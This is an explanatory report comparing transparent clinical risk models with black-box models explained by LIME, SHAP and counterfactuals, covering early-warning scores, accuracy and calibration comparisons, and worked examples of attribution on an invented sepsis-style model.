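# Explaining clinical risk models: transparent models, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals compared on speed, interpretability and clinician trust

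## Clinical risk models and three ways to explain a prediction

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as death, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or transfer to intensive care. Hospitals use these models to decide which patients need attention first and which need closer monitoring. The data usually come from the patient's record and include age, vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and treatments.

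Clinicians can work through some risk models by hand, but many newer ones are black boxes, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. If a black box reports only "50% risk", the clinician cannot tell whether that figure is based on the patient's breathing or on a typing error in the record. Developers have three main ways to explain a prediction. They can build a transparent model, which is simple enough that its structure is the explanation. They can keep the black box and use a method such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) or SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. Or they can give a counterfactual explanation, which is a version of the patient's data, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different result.

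### A bedside score and a machine-learning model

The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), is a bedside score for spotting patients who are getting worse. NHS England requires it in ambulance services and acute hospitals, according to the 2026 systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. A nurse takes routine observations and looks up the points for each, from 0 to 3, on the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A respiratory rate of 26 breaths a minute scores 3 points, an oxygen saturation of 93% scores 2 on the standard scale, and a pulse of 115 scores 2. If everything else is normal and the patient is breathing ordinary air, the total is 7.

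Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency response by a team that includes staff with critical care skills. The total is a count of points, not a probability, though the College links it to low, medium or high risk. It needs no separate explanation because the chart shows that breathing rate supplied 3 of the 7 points.

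*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning model for the same job. eCARTv5 estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its 97 inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, the time of day and recent trends. It combines them with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The software recalculates the score whenever a new observation enters the record.

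On 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals, eCARTv5 reached an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.766 for the original NEWS. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ends badly than to one that does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The gap does not show how much accuracy a transparent model gives up, because eCARTv5 also uses 97 inputs and NEWS only a handful. Only 14.2% of eCARTv5 scores above its high-risk threshold, and 9.9% of NEWS scores of 7 or more, preceded a death or transfer within a day. The rest were false alarms in this narrow sense, so a clinician who receives a high-risk score has to judge whether it is right.

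### Terms for sorting the methods

An intrinsic explanation is the model's own structure, as with NEWS2. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method run after the model is trained. Reducing the number of inputs is not enough to make a model intrinsically interpretable. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) discusses a model by Yang and colleagues that predicts *E. coli* infection, developed on the records of 52,554 intensive care patients. Yang's team cut the inputs to 28 with a technique that produces sparse, readable models, but they deployed a support vector machine, a black box that they needed SHAP to interpret.

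Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs. It alters the input data and summarises how the predictions change. A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model, such as the splits in a decision tree or the weights in a neural network.

Explanations also differ in whether they cover one patient's prediction (local) or the whole model (global). Churpek and colleagues give a global explanation when they report that the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours is eCARTv5's most important input. That ranking doesn't explain a particular patient's risk, because the patient may be breathing normally and be at risk for some other reason.

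Textbooks often draw these terms as a single branching tree. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* shows model-agnostic methods as a branch of post hoc methods, and local methods as a branch of model-agnostic ones. The diagram is handy, but it has no obvious place for TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, which is post hoc, local and model-specific. It is safer to treat the terms as separate axes and place each method on all of them.

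| Method | Source of the explanation | Models it can explain | Scope | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score or short rule list | The model itself (intrinsic) | Only itself | Global and local | Points or rules |
| LIME | Post hoc | Any | Local | Attribution |
| KernelSHAP | Post hoc | Any | Local; global when pooled over patients | Attribution |
| TreeSHAP | Post hoc | Tree models only | Local; global when pooled over patients | Attribution |
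| Most counterfactual methods | Post hoc | Any | Local | Altered patient data |
| Anchors | Post hoc | Any | Local | IF-THEN rule |

An attribution, in the last column, is an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction.

Comparisons of the speed of SHAP and LIME can conflict when they don't specify which version of SHAP they mean. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, list SHAP as model-agnostic and recommend LIME as often the more efficient choice for large datasets. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as the more computationally demanding of the two. Both can be right, because Padmanabhan and colleagues mean standard SHAP, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while the other source compares LIME with model-specific versions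 such as TreeSHAP.

A rule can be the model itself or a description of another model. In a rule list, the rule that a patient satisfies produces the prediction. Anchors, a post hoc method, finds an IF-THEN rule under which a black box's prediction almost always stays the same. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a neural network with 55 inputs. If lactate, delivered oxygen, respiratory rate and heart rate are each above a stated level at stated times, changes to the other inputs are unlikely to take the patient out of the high-risk group. On a screen this looks just like a rule from a rule list, but the network did not use it to reach its prediction.

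Brown and colleagues used Integrated Gradients as their attribution method. It works only on models whose gradients can be computed, such as neural networks, so it could not explain eCARTv5's trees. The researchers call all the explanation types they tested model-agnostic, which is true of attribution as a type but not of Integrated Gradients.

Intrinsic and post hoc explanations are less distinct than they appear in the table. Molnar's example is linear regression, where an input's Shapley value, the quantity SHAP computes, equals its coefficient times the patient's value, minus the average of that product over all patients. For such a model, calculating each input's contribution from the formula gives the same numbers as running SHAP.

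### What to measure

"Fast", "interpretable" and "trusted" each cover more than one measurement, and a method can do well on one and badly on its neighbour.

Speed includes the time to compute explanations for one case or a whole population, and the time a clinician needs to read the result. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) estimates that explaining 137,778 mortality predictions by neural networks would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. The paper calls such methods infeasible at scale, which is fair for the full set, but this is only about 8 seconds and 2 seconds per prediction, which a doctor with one patient might accept. Faster computers don't shorten reading time. In Brown and colleagues' study, attributions listed five to seven inputs, counterfactuals three to five, and rules two to six conditions, and a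 clinician has to compare each item with what is known about the patient.

Interpretability has two parts, faithfulness and understanding. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers can test it without clinicians, for instance by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes as much as the explanation implies. Understanding is what the clinician learns from the explanation, and measuring it requires people. A faithful explanation may still teach clinicians little. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) points out that a ranked list of variables does not amount to the account of the disease process that clinicians use to check a prediction. A clear and plausible explanation that misdescribes the model seems more dangerous, because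 it gives the reader no warning. Brown and colleagues also separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. A nurse can understand that a lower heart rate would have reduced the risk score and still know very little about how the model works.

Clinicians can express trust in a model through their statements or their behaviour. Brown and colleagues measured stated trust by asking 39 nurses and physicians how far they agreed, on a scale from −2 to +2, that an explanation had increased their trust in the model. Behavioural trust concerns whether the clinician then follows the prediction, orders a test or calls the emergency team. The study also included a measure between the two, in which participants listed the five features they considered most important for a patient and could revise the list after seeing each explanation. Unlike a rating, a revised list is evidence that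 a clinician's thinking changed, but it is not evidence that the patient would have received different care.

The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following a wrong output is called over-reliance. An explanation that made all predictions more convincing by the same amount would increase over-reliance, so more trust is not always better. Only a study that includes some wrong predictions can detect over-reliance.

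### Triage and audit

The purpose of triage, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), is to sort patients rapidly so that those in most immediate need come first. The handbook is the manual for a five-level scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* (Mostafa and El-Atawi, 2025) puts the time available at two to five minutes. An early-warning alert on a ward creates similar time pressure. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a nurse who finds a score of 5 or more must inform the medical team immediately. An explanation for triage therefore has to concern one patient, arrive within seconds or at most a few minutes, and be short enough to read while doing something else.

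The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubts that clinicians can review a model's reasons under time pressure. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA says in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. This is a regulator's judgement and not an experimental result, but it means that a developer cannot take a triage model outside device regulation by attaching an explanation to it.

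An audit examines a model's behaviour over thousands of cases, with no clinician waiting. The auditor may be looking for inputs the model should not rely on. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that depended on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. Reading time hardly matters, because an auditor can spend an afternoon on one odd pattern, but the time needed to compute explanations for a whole population matters a great deal. Churpek and colleagues' retrospective test produced 132.9 million eCARTv5 scores, and explaining them all at 8 seconds each would take more than thirty years. An auditor would explain only a sample, but even a few hundred thousand scores would take weeks at that rate, though the faster TreeSHAP exists for models of this type. Faithfulness also matters more than in triage, because the auditor is studying the model itself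 and has no patient at hand whose condition might expose a misleading explanation.

### An example patient

A small invented model makes the methods easier to compare. It gives every patient a starting risk of 5%. It adds 5 percentage points if the patient is over 75, 10 if the respiratory rate is over 24 breaths a minute, and 10 if blood lactate, which can rise when tissues are short of oxygen, is over 2 millimoles per litre. If respiratory rate and lactate are both raised, it adds a further 20. In symbols:

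risk (%) = 5 + 5A + 10R + 10L + 20RL

Each letter is 1 if the patient has the feature (A for age, R for respiratory rate, L for lactate) and 0 otherwise. The model raises an alert when the risk is 30% or more. The example patient has all three features, so the risk is 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 50%.

| Age over 75 | Respiratory rate over 24 | Lactate over 2 | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5% | No |
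| Yes | No | No | 10% | No |
| No | Yes | No | 15% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 15% | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20% | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 45% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% | Yes |

The extra 20 points make this patient's prediction hard to explain because they depend on both respiratory rate and lactate. With a normal respiratory rate and nothing else changed, the risk would be 20%, a drop of 30 points. With normal lactate instead, it would also drop by 30 points. A younger patient with the same results would have a risk 5 points lower. These drops add up to 65 points, but the patient is only 45 points above the starting risk, because the extra 20 points are counted in both the respiratory rate drop and the lactate drop.

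With three yes-or-no inputs, anyone can check an explanation against the complete table. If eCARTv5's 97 inputs were all yes-or-no, the table would have 2^97 rows, about 1.6 × 10^29. An explanation method for a real model therefore has to sample the rows or exploit the model's structure.

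## What a transparent model shows for one patient

The main types of transparent model for patient data are points scores, rule lists and additive models with pairwise terms. Each shows a clinician something different about the example patient, whose risk is 50%.

### Points scores

Many points scores, unlike NEWS2, come with a printed table that converts the total to a probability. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) includes one for the risk that a breast lesion is cancerous. An irregular shape adds 4 points, a spiculated (spiky) margin 2 and an age of 60 or over 3. An oval shape subtracts 2 and a circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin subtracts 5. A 65-year-old with an irregular, circumscribed lesion has 4 − 5 + 3 = 2 points, which converts to a risk of 50%. A 55-year-old with the same lesion has −1 points, which converts to 28.6%.

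The conversion table usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve, so the same number of points can change the risk by different amounts. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents a 15-variable card for the risk of dying in hospital after admission to intensive care. Adding 7 points raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% for a patient who starts at 4 points, and from 30% to 50% for one who starts at 60.

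The invented model converts to points: 1 for age, 2 for respiratory rate and 2 for lactate. If totals of 0 to 5 stand for 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 50%, the score reproduces all eight risks. The example patient has 5 points, and without the 2 for lactate would have 3 points and a risk of 20%. But the conversion table shows the extra 20 percentage points for having both abnormalities only as a jump between 3 and 4 points, and a reader can't tell what causes it. A logistic curve can't make that jump. One that runs from 5% at 0 points to 50% at 5 gives 24% at 3 points and 36% at 4, where the model gives 20% and 45%.

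Developers used to set the points by expert judgement or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. Rounding can do real damage: in Liu and colleagues' example, weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes, searches directly for the whole numbers that minimise

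average of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

Here y is +1 for patients who had the outcome and −1 for the others. The first term is the logistic loss, which is large when the score has the wrong sign and is far from zero. The second term adds a penalty λ for each input the model uses, so an input stays only if it lowers the loss by more than λ.

Insisting on whole numbers makes the problem NP-hard, and RiskSLIM's search can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. FasterRisk finds a good approximate answer in three steps:

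1. It builds a model with decimal weights, adding one input at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each size.
2. It swaps single inputs in and out, and keeps every variant whose loss is close to the best.
3. It multiplies each variant's weights by about 20 different constants, rounds them one by one, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The constant goes into the conversion table, so the user still sees whole points.

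In Liu and colleagues' tests, RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute time limit on five of six datasets, while FasterRisk finished within minutes. Zhu and colleagues extended FasterRisk so that a developer can cap the number of clinical variables and make the predicted risk rise steadily with an input such as bilirubin. Training the extended version on 30,238 patients took up to two hours on a laptop.

### Rule lists and small trees

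The order of a rule list matters, because the first rule that the patient meets determines the prediction. In a small decision tree, the answers to a few yes-or-no questions lead down one path to a prediction. For the example model, a single rule is enough to get every alert right:

IF respiratory rate is over 24 AND lactate is over 2, THEN alert; ELSE no alert.

This rule shows that the two abnormalities matter together, which the points card did not show. If either were normal, there would be no alert. But the rule does not distinguish a 45% risk from a 50% risk, so the explanation leaves out age. It also treats all patients without an alert alike, although their risks run from 5% to 20%, and a nurse deciding whom to check next may care more about that fourfold difference. A list that gave every risk exactly would need six lines, one for each distinct value.

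The usual way of learning rules encourages this loss of detail. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), another algorithm in Rudin's paper, minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, a new rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. The single alert rule already makes no errors, so anything added to it would only cost more. Liu and colleagues make a related point, that a method which optimises one yes-or-no decision generally can't be well calibrated as a risk score. (A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome.)

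Older tree-building methods such as CART pick one condition at a time and prune afterwards. Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS avoids checking every possible rule list by proving that whole groups of lists cannot beat the best one. On a dataset of criminal records, it found an optimal list of three rules in under a minute. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, using a language model to write the rules. The model drafts a short program from statistical summaries of the training data, then edits it in small steps in response to errors. The system keeps each valid version, so a reviewer can see how the rules changed.

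### Additive models with pairwise terms

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, has the form

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve or table for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-way table for a pair of inputs. The function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. For probabilities it is normally the log-odds, the logarithm of risk ÷ (1 − risk).

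An EBM learns its curves by cyclic boosting. It builds small trees in sequence, as eCARTv5 does, but each tree may use only one input. The software fits a small tree to age, adds a small fraction of its correction to the model, does the same for respiratory rate and then lactate, and returns to age. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds for the best accuracy, with a learning rate of 0.01. Because no tree mixes inputs, the age trees together depend only on age, and the software can store them as one table. It also finds pairs of inputs for which a joint table improves the model.

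The invented model already has this form, with g leaving the risk unchanged:

| Term | Contribution for the example patient |
|---|---|
| Starting risk | 5 |
| Age over 75 | +5 |
| Respiratory rate over 24 | +10 |
| Lactate over 2 | +10 |
| Both raised | +20 |
| Total | 50% |

The formula is the explanation. It gives the exact risk, shows the effect of age, and has a separate term for the combination, so nobody has to decide how much of the 20 to attribute to lactate. Without that pairwise term, the formula could not give the exact risk. If all eight types of patient are equally common, the closest additive formula is 5A + 20R + 20L, which is wrong by 5 percentage points for every type.

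Even an exact formula can be written in more than one way, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is the average risk of 22.5% instead of the risk for a patient with no abnormalities, the same prediction becomes 22.5 + 2.5 for age + 10 for respiratory rate + 10 for lactate + 5 for the pair. The total is still 50%, but the pairwise term now looks small, so a clinician has to know which baseline was used. Log-odds units also need explaining, because a contribution of +0.7 doubles the odds but has no fixed value in percentage points.

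For all these models, the slow search happens only once, during training. Nori and colleagues found that EBMs were somewhat slower to train than similar methods but among the fastest at making predictions, which takes only table lookups and additions. The explanation is the list of numbers the program adds to get the score, so it takes almost no extra computation, and an auditor could have one for every score the model produced.

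### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop RiskSLIM, CORELS and FasterRisk, argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. One of her reasons is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be a transparent model that could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the user can't tell whether the current case is in the other 10%.

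This objection is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual such as "With normal lactate, the model would give 20%" can be exactly true of a black box without being able to replace it. Rudin's other objection to such explanations is that they leave out too much to show how the model reached its result.

Rudin also objects to black boxes on practical grounds. A clinician often knows something that is not in the database, and a black box makes it hard to judge how much that should change the risk estimate. Long input lists also lead to mistakes. If people type in 130 items with a 1% error rate per item, more than half the forms will contain at least one error.

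Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between transparency and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict electrical faults in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. Rudin also conjectures that a typical finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set, and that a large set probably contains a simple model.

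Xu and colleagues reported in 2026 that their readable rule programs performed comparably to leading methods. They also raised the standard objection to simple models in medicine, which is that transparent models are often too limited to capture complex non-linear patterns and interactions, and said that models people can oversee often struggle to match black boxes.

### Accuracy on the same patients

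A fair test of transparent and black-box models uses the same patients and inputs for both. In recent tests, the transparent model is usually logistic regression, an additive model with one weight for each input. The usual black boxes are boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables.

In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* predicts deaths after admission to intensive care from the first day's vital signs, and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) predicts returns to hospital. *Prediction of the Risk of Adverse Clinical Outcomes with Machine Learning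 Techniques* also compares models, for predicting death among people with chronic diseases, and *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* does the same for people over 100.

| Prediction | Source | Logistic regression (AUROC) | Black box (AUROC) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after intensive care admission | *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* | 0.728 | 0.803 (XGBoost) | 0.075 |
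| Hospital dataset 1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.887 (TabPFN) | 0.056 |
| Readmission | *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* | 0.675 | 0.696 (XGBoost) | 0.021 |
| Hospital dataset 5 | Wu and colleagues | 0.887 | 0.901 (TabPFN) | 0.014 |
| Death with chronic disease | *Prediction of the Risk of Adverse Clinical Outcomes with Machine Learning Techniques* | 0.883 | 0.896 (XGBoost) | 0.013 |
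| Death within a year, centenarians | *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* | 0.704 | 0.707 (XGBoost) | 0.003 |
| Hospital dataset 2 | Wu and colleagues | 0.785 | 0.786 (CatBoost) | 0.001 |

Rudin's claim holds to within about 0.02 in five of the seven rows. The intensive care gap of 0.075 is too large to dismiss. But a heart rate can be dangerous when it is very low or very high, which an EBM's curve can represent and a single weight can't. The study did not test an EBM, so some of the gap may be there because the transparent model was linear, rather than because it was transparent.

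A small gap in AUROC can also matter at the risk threshold at which a hospital acts. In the chronic disease comparison, the transparent model identified 33.6% of the patients who died, and XGBoost identified 45.3%. XGBoost also wrongly flagged more survivors (1.4% against 0.9%), so part of the difference comes from where each model's threshold fell.

Calibration results are less consistent. Many studies report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower score is better, but it reflects ranking as well as calibration. On Wu and colleagues' dataset 2, logistic regression and TabPFN both scored 0.192, and on dataset 5 TabPFN scored slightly better, at 0.124 against logistic regression's 0.134. In the readmission study, XGBoost ranked patients best, with the highest AUROC, but its probabilities were much less accurate than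 LightGBM's, with a Brier score of 0.217 against 0.146.

Few clinical comparisons include modern transparent models, but Zhu and colleagues' 2023 comparison is an exception. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) had the highest AUROC, but it used about a million parameters, while their points scores used at most 82. They still describe the scores as on par with black boxes. The scores' AUROC rose with the number of variables, from 0.813 with 10 to 0.836 with 15 and 0.858 with 40. The 15-variable score was also well calibrated overall, with 0.996 actual deaths for every death it predicted. For SAPS II, an established intensive care score, the ratio was 0.485, so it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. That comparison favours the new score because the researchers had trained it on patients from the same database.

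### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN belongs to a newer group of models called tabular foundation models. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) lists 45 of them. Models like TabPFN take a hospital's past cases as a prompt and predict a new patient's risk in one pass, without being fitted to those cases. They are even harder to inspect than boosted trees, because there is no separate model of the disease to examine.

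Their accuracy does not clearly justify that loss. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN 2.5 against twelve established models on twelve tasks. TabPFN beat the best of them on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC, and its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The best established model was always a tree ensemble, not logistic regression or a single decision tree, so the result supports black-box tree ensembles more than transparent models. Results vary in other studies. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, competitive on emergency department data but less impressive on intensive care data. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* reports that,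 for acute kidney injury, TabPFN ranked patients best, ahead of linear models, and was well calibrated.

Real data show only whether a patient had the event, not the patient's true risk. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared three current foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events. One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. On this measure, the foundation models matched the regression, within fairly wide margins, in 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios and did better in four, all with only 200 patients and a 3% event rate. In a wider set of random designs, their predictions were closer to the true risks than the regression's by more than one percentage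 point in 25% to 38% of cases, mostly those with small samples and many inputs, and were never worse by that much.

A foundation model may help when data are scarce, but a readable regression is often as well calibrated. A more flexible transparent model can be less well calibrated. With 200 patients, an additive model with smooth curves had the worst calibration of any method Ebrahim could score, with predictions that differed from the true risk by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. On real data, no model stayed well calibrated when the event rate differed between populations. Adjusting the predictions with 500 local patients removed most of the error for both the regression and the foundation models.

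A pretrained model may also be transparent. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. For now, a developer can hardly tell how much transparent and black-box models will differ in accuracy on a new dataset without fitting both. Rudin proposed a rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

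### Limits of a readable model

A transparent model shows exactly how it reached a prediction, but an equally good model might explain the same patient's risk differently. This often happens when inputs are correlated, because one can substitute for another. Liu and colleagues built a second breast lesion score from the same data. It gives no points for an oval shape and adds 1 point for patients aged 45 or over. The two scores are almost equally accurate, with test AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features, the first gives −2 points and a risk of 22.8%, and the second gives 1 point and 34.6%. The oval shape lowers the estimate only in the first score. Rudin sees an advantage in having several good models, because experts can choose the one that makes most medical sense, but the patient's explanation still depends on that choice.

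The points and curves describe past patients, including the effects of their treatment, rather than the disease itself. This is why an additive model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it.

A long transparent model can be hard to read even for one patient. In a rule list, the 150th rule applies only if the patient matched none of the 149 before it, so that rule alone can be a poor summary of why the patient got the prediction, even if it is short. Additive models can also be large. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the EBM had about a thousand parameters, as many as the boosted trees. One patient's prediction uses only a fraction of these, but an EBM with eCARTv5's 97 inputs would still produce at least 97 contributions. Showing only the ten largest keeps the screen readable, but the many small ones left out may add up to something important.

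The inputs may also be less transparent than the formula. Zhu and colleagues' card uses the highest or lowest value of many measurements over the first 24 hours, so a nurse can't check it against the monitor alone. Their models could also use whether a measurement was missing, which may reflect a doctor's decision not to order a test. If one input were the output of a neural network run on the patient's notes, the sum would still be easy to follow, but the reason for that input's value would be hidden.

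A model can be open to inspection and still explain little to the person using it. A Bayesian network shows its inputs as a diagram of linked probabilities. In *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors*, one predicted depression combined with poor lung function about as well as XGBoost, with AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.658 on new cases. Although every link in such a network is visible, clinicians have given a Bayesian network low ratings as an explanation.

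## How LIME and SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs

An additive model shows how much each input added to a patient's risk, because those amounts are the terms of its formula. A black box such as eCARTv5 has no such terms, so LIME and SHAP construct a set of them for one patient at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that both methods give explanations of the same form:

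g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if input i keeps the patient's value and 0 if another value replaces it, φᵢ is the input's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. The formula has no term for a pair of inputs, but in the invented model, 20 of the example patient's 50 percentage points depend on respiratory rate and lactate together. An explanation of this form has to divide those 20 points between the two inputs, and LIME and SHAP use different rules to do so.

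### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, published the LIME algorithm, which explains one prediction in four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the case. Each copy keeps some of the patient's values and replaces the others.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the patient and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
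4. Choose at most K inputs and fit a linear model to the outputs, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the inputs with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

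The example patient has only eight possible copies, one for each row of the model's table. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is again 5A + 20R + 20L. The coefficient of 20 for respiratory rate is the average of the 10 points a raised rate adds when lactate is normal and the 30 it adds when lactate is raised. With K set to 2, LIME would drop age and show only respiratory rate and lactate.

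The coefficient changes when closer copies are given more weight. Suppose each altered input cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. Copies that keep the raised lactate then hold 80% of the total weight, and the coefficient for respiratory rate becomes 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26. As each altered input cuts the weight more sharply, that share approaches 100% and the coefficient approaches 30.

| Weight of a copy with one altered input, relative to the patient | Starting value | Age | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Fitted risk for the patient |
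|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 45% |
| 1/4 | −7.8 | 5 | 26 | 26 | 49.2% |
| Close to 0 | −15 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The narrow version correctly estimates how far the risk would fall if only the respiratory rate were normal. Its starting value is −15%, which is impossible as a risk, because the line doesn't fit patients who differ from this one in several ways. The wide version fits the whole table moderately well but gives this patient a risk of 45% instead of 50%. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a poor choice of neighbourhood can make LIME pick up noise instead of the model's behaviour.

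LIME cannot try every possible altered copy of a real model's input, so it draws a random sample. Any large enough sample gives the same coefficients if the black box is linear, but otherwise the coefficients depend partly on the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the proximity weights made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but later work was more doubtful. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling and fitting as sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and Padmanabhan and colleagues say small changes in sampling can alter a single patient's explanation.

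LIME can at least measure how well its line fits the copies. In the example, the equally weighted fit accounts for 89% of the variation in the eight risks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users such a figure, because a model that is strongly non-linear near the patient may have no faithful linear explanation.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that dates from 1953 and shares a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. If v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and M is the number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

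φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output that input i makes, over every order in which the inputs could become known.

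Suppose that an unknown input takes the value of a reference patient who has none of the three features and a risk of 5%. For respiratory rate, the calculation is:

| Inputs already known | Risk before | Risk after adding respiratory rate | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 10 | 1/3 |
| Age | 10% | 20% | 10 | 1/6 |
| Lactate | 15% | 45% | 30 | 1/6 |
| Age and lactate | 20% | 50% | 30 | 1/3 |

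The weighted average is 20 points. Lactate also gets 20 and age gets 5, so the three values add up to the 45-point difference between the reference patient and the example patient. The two interacting inputs each get half of the extra 20 points.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the patient.
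- Missingness: an input that the explanation treats as missing gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

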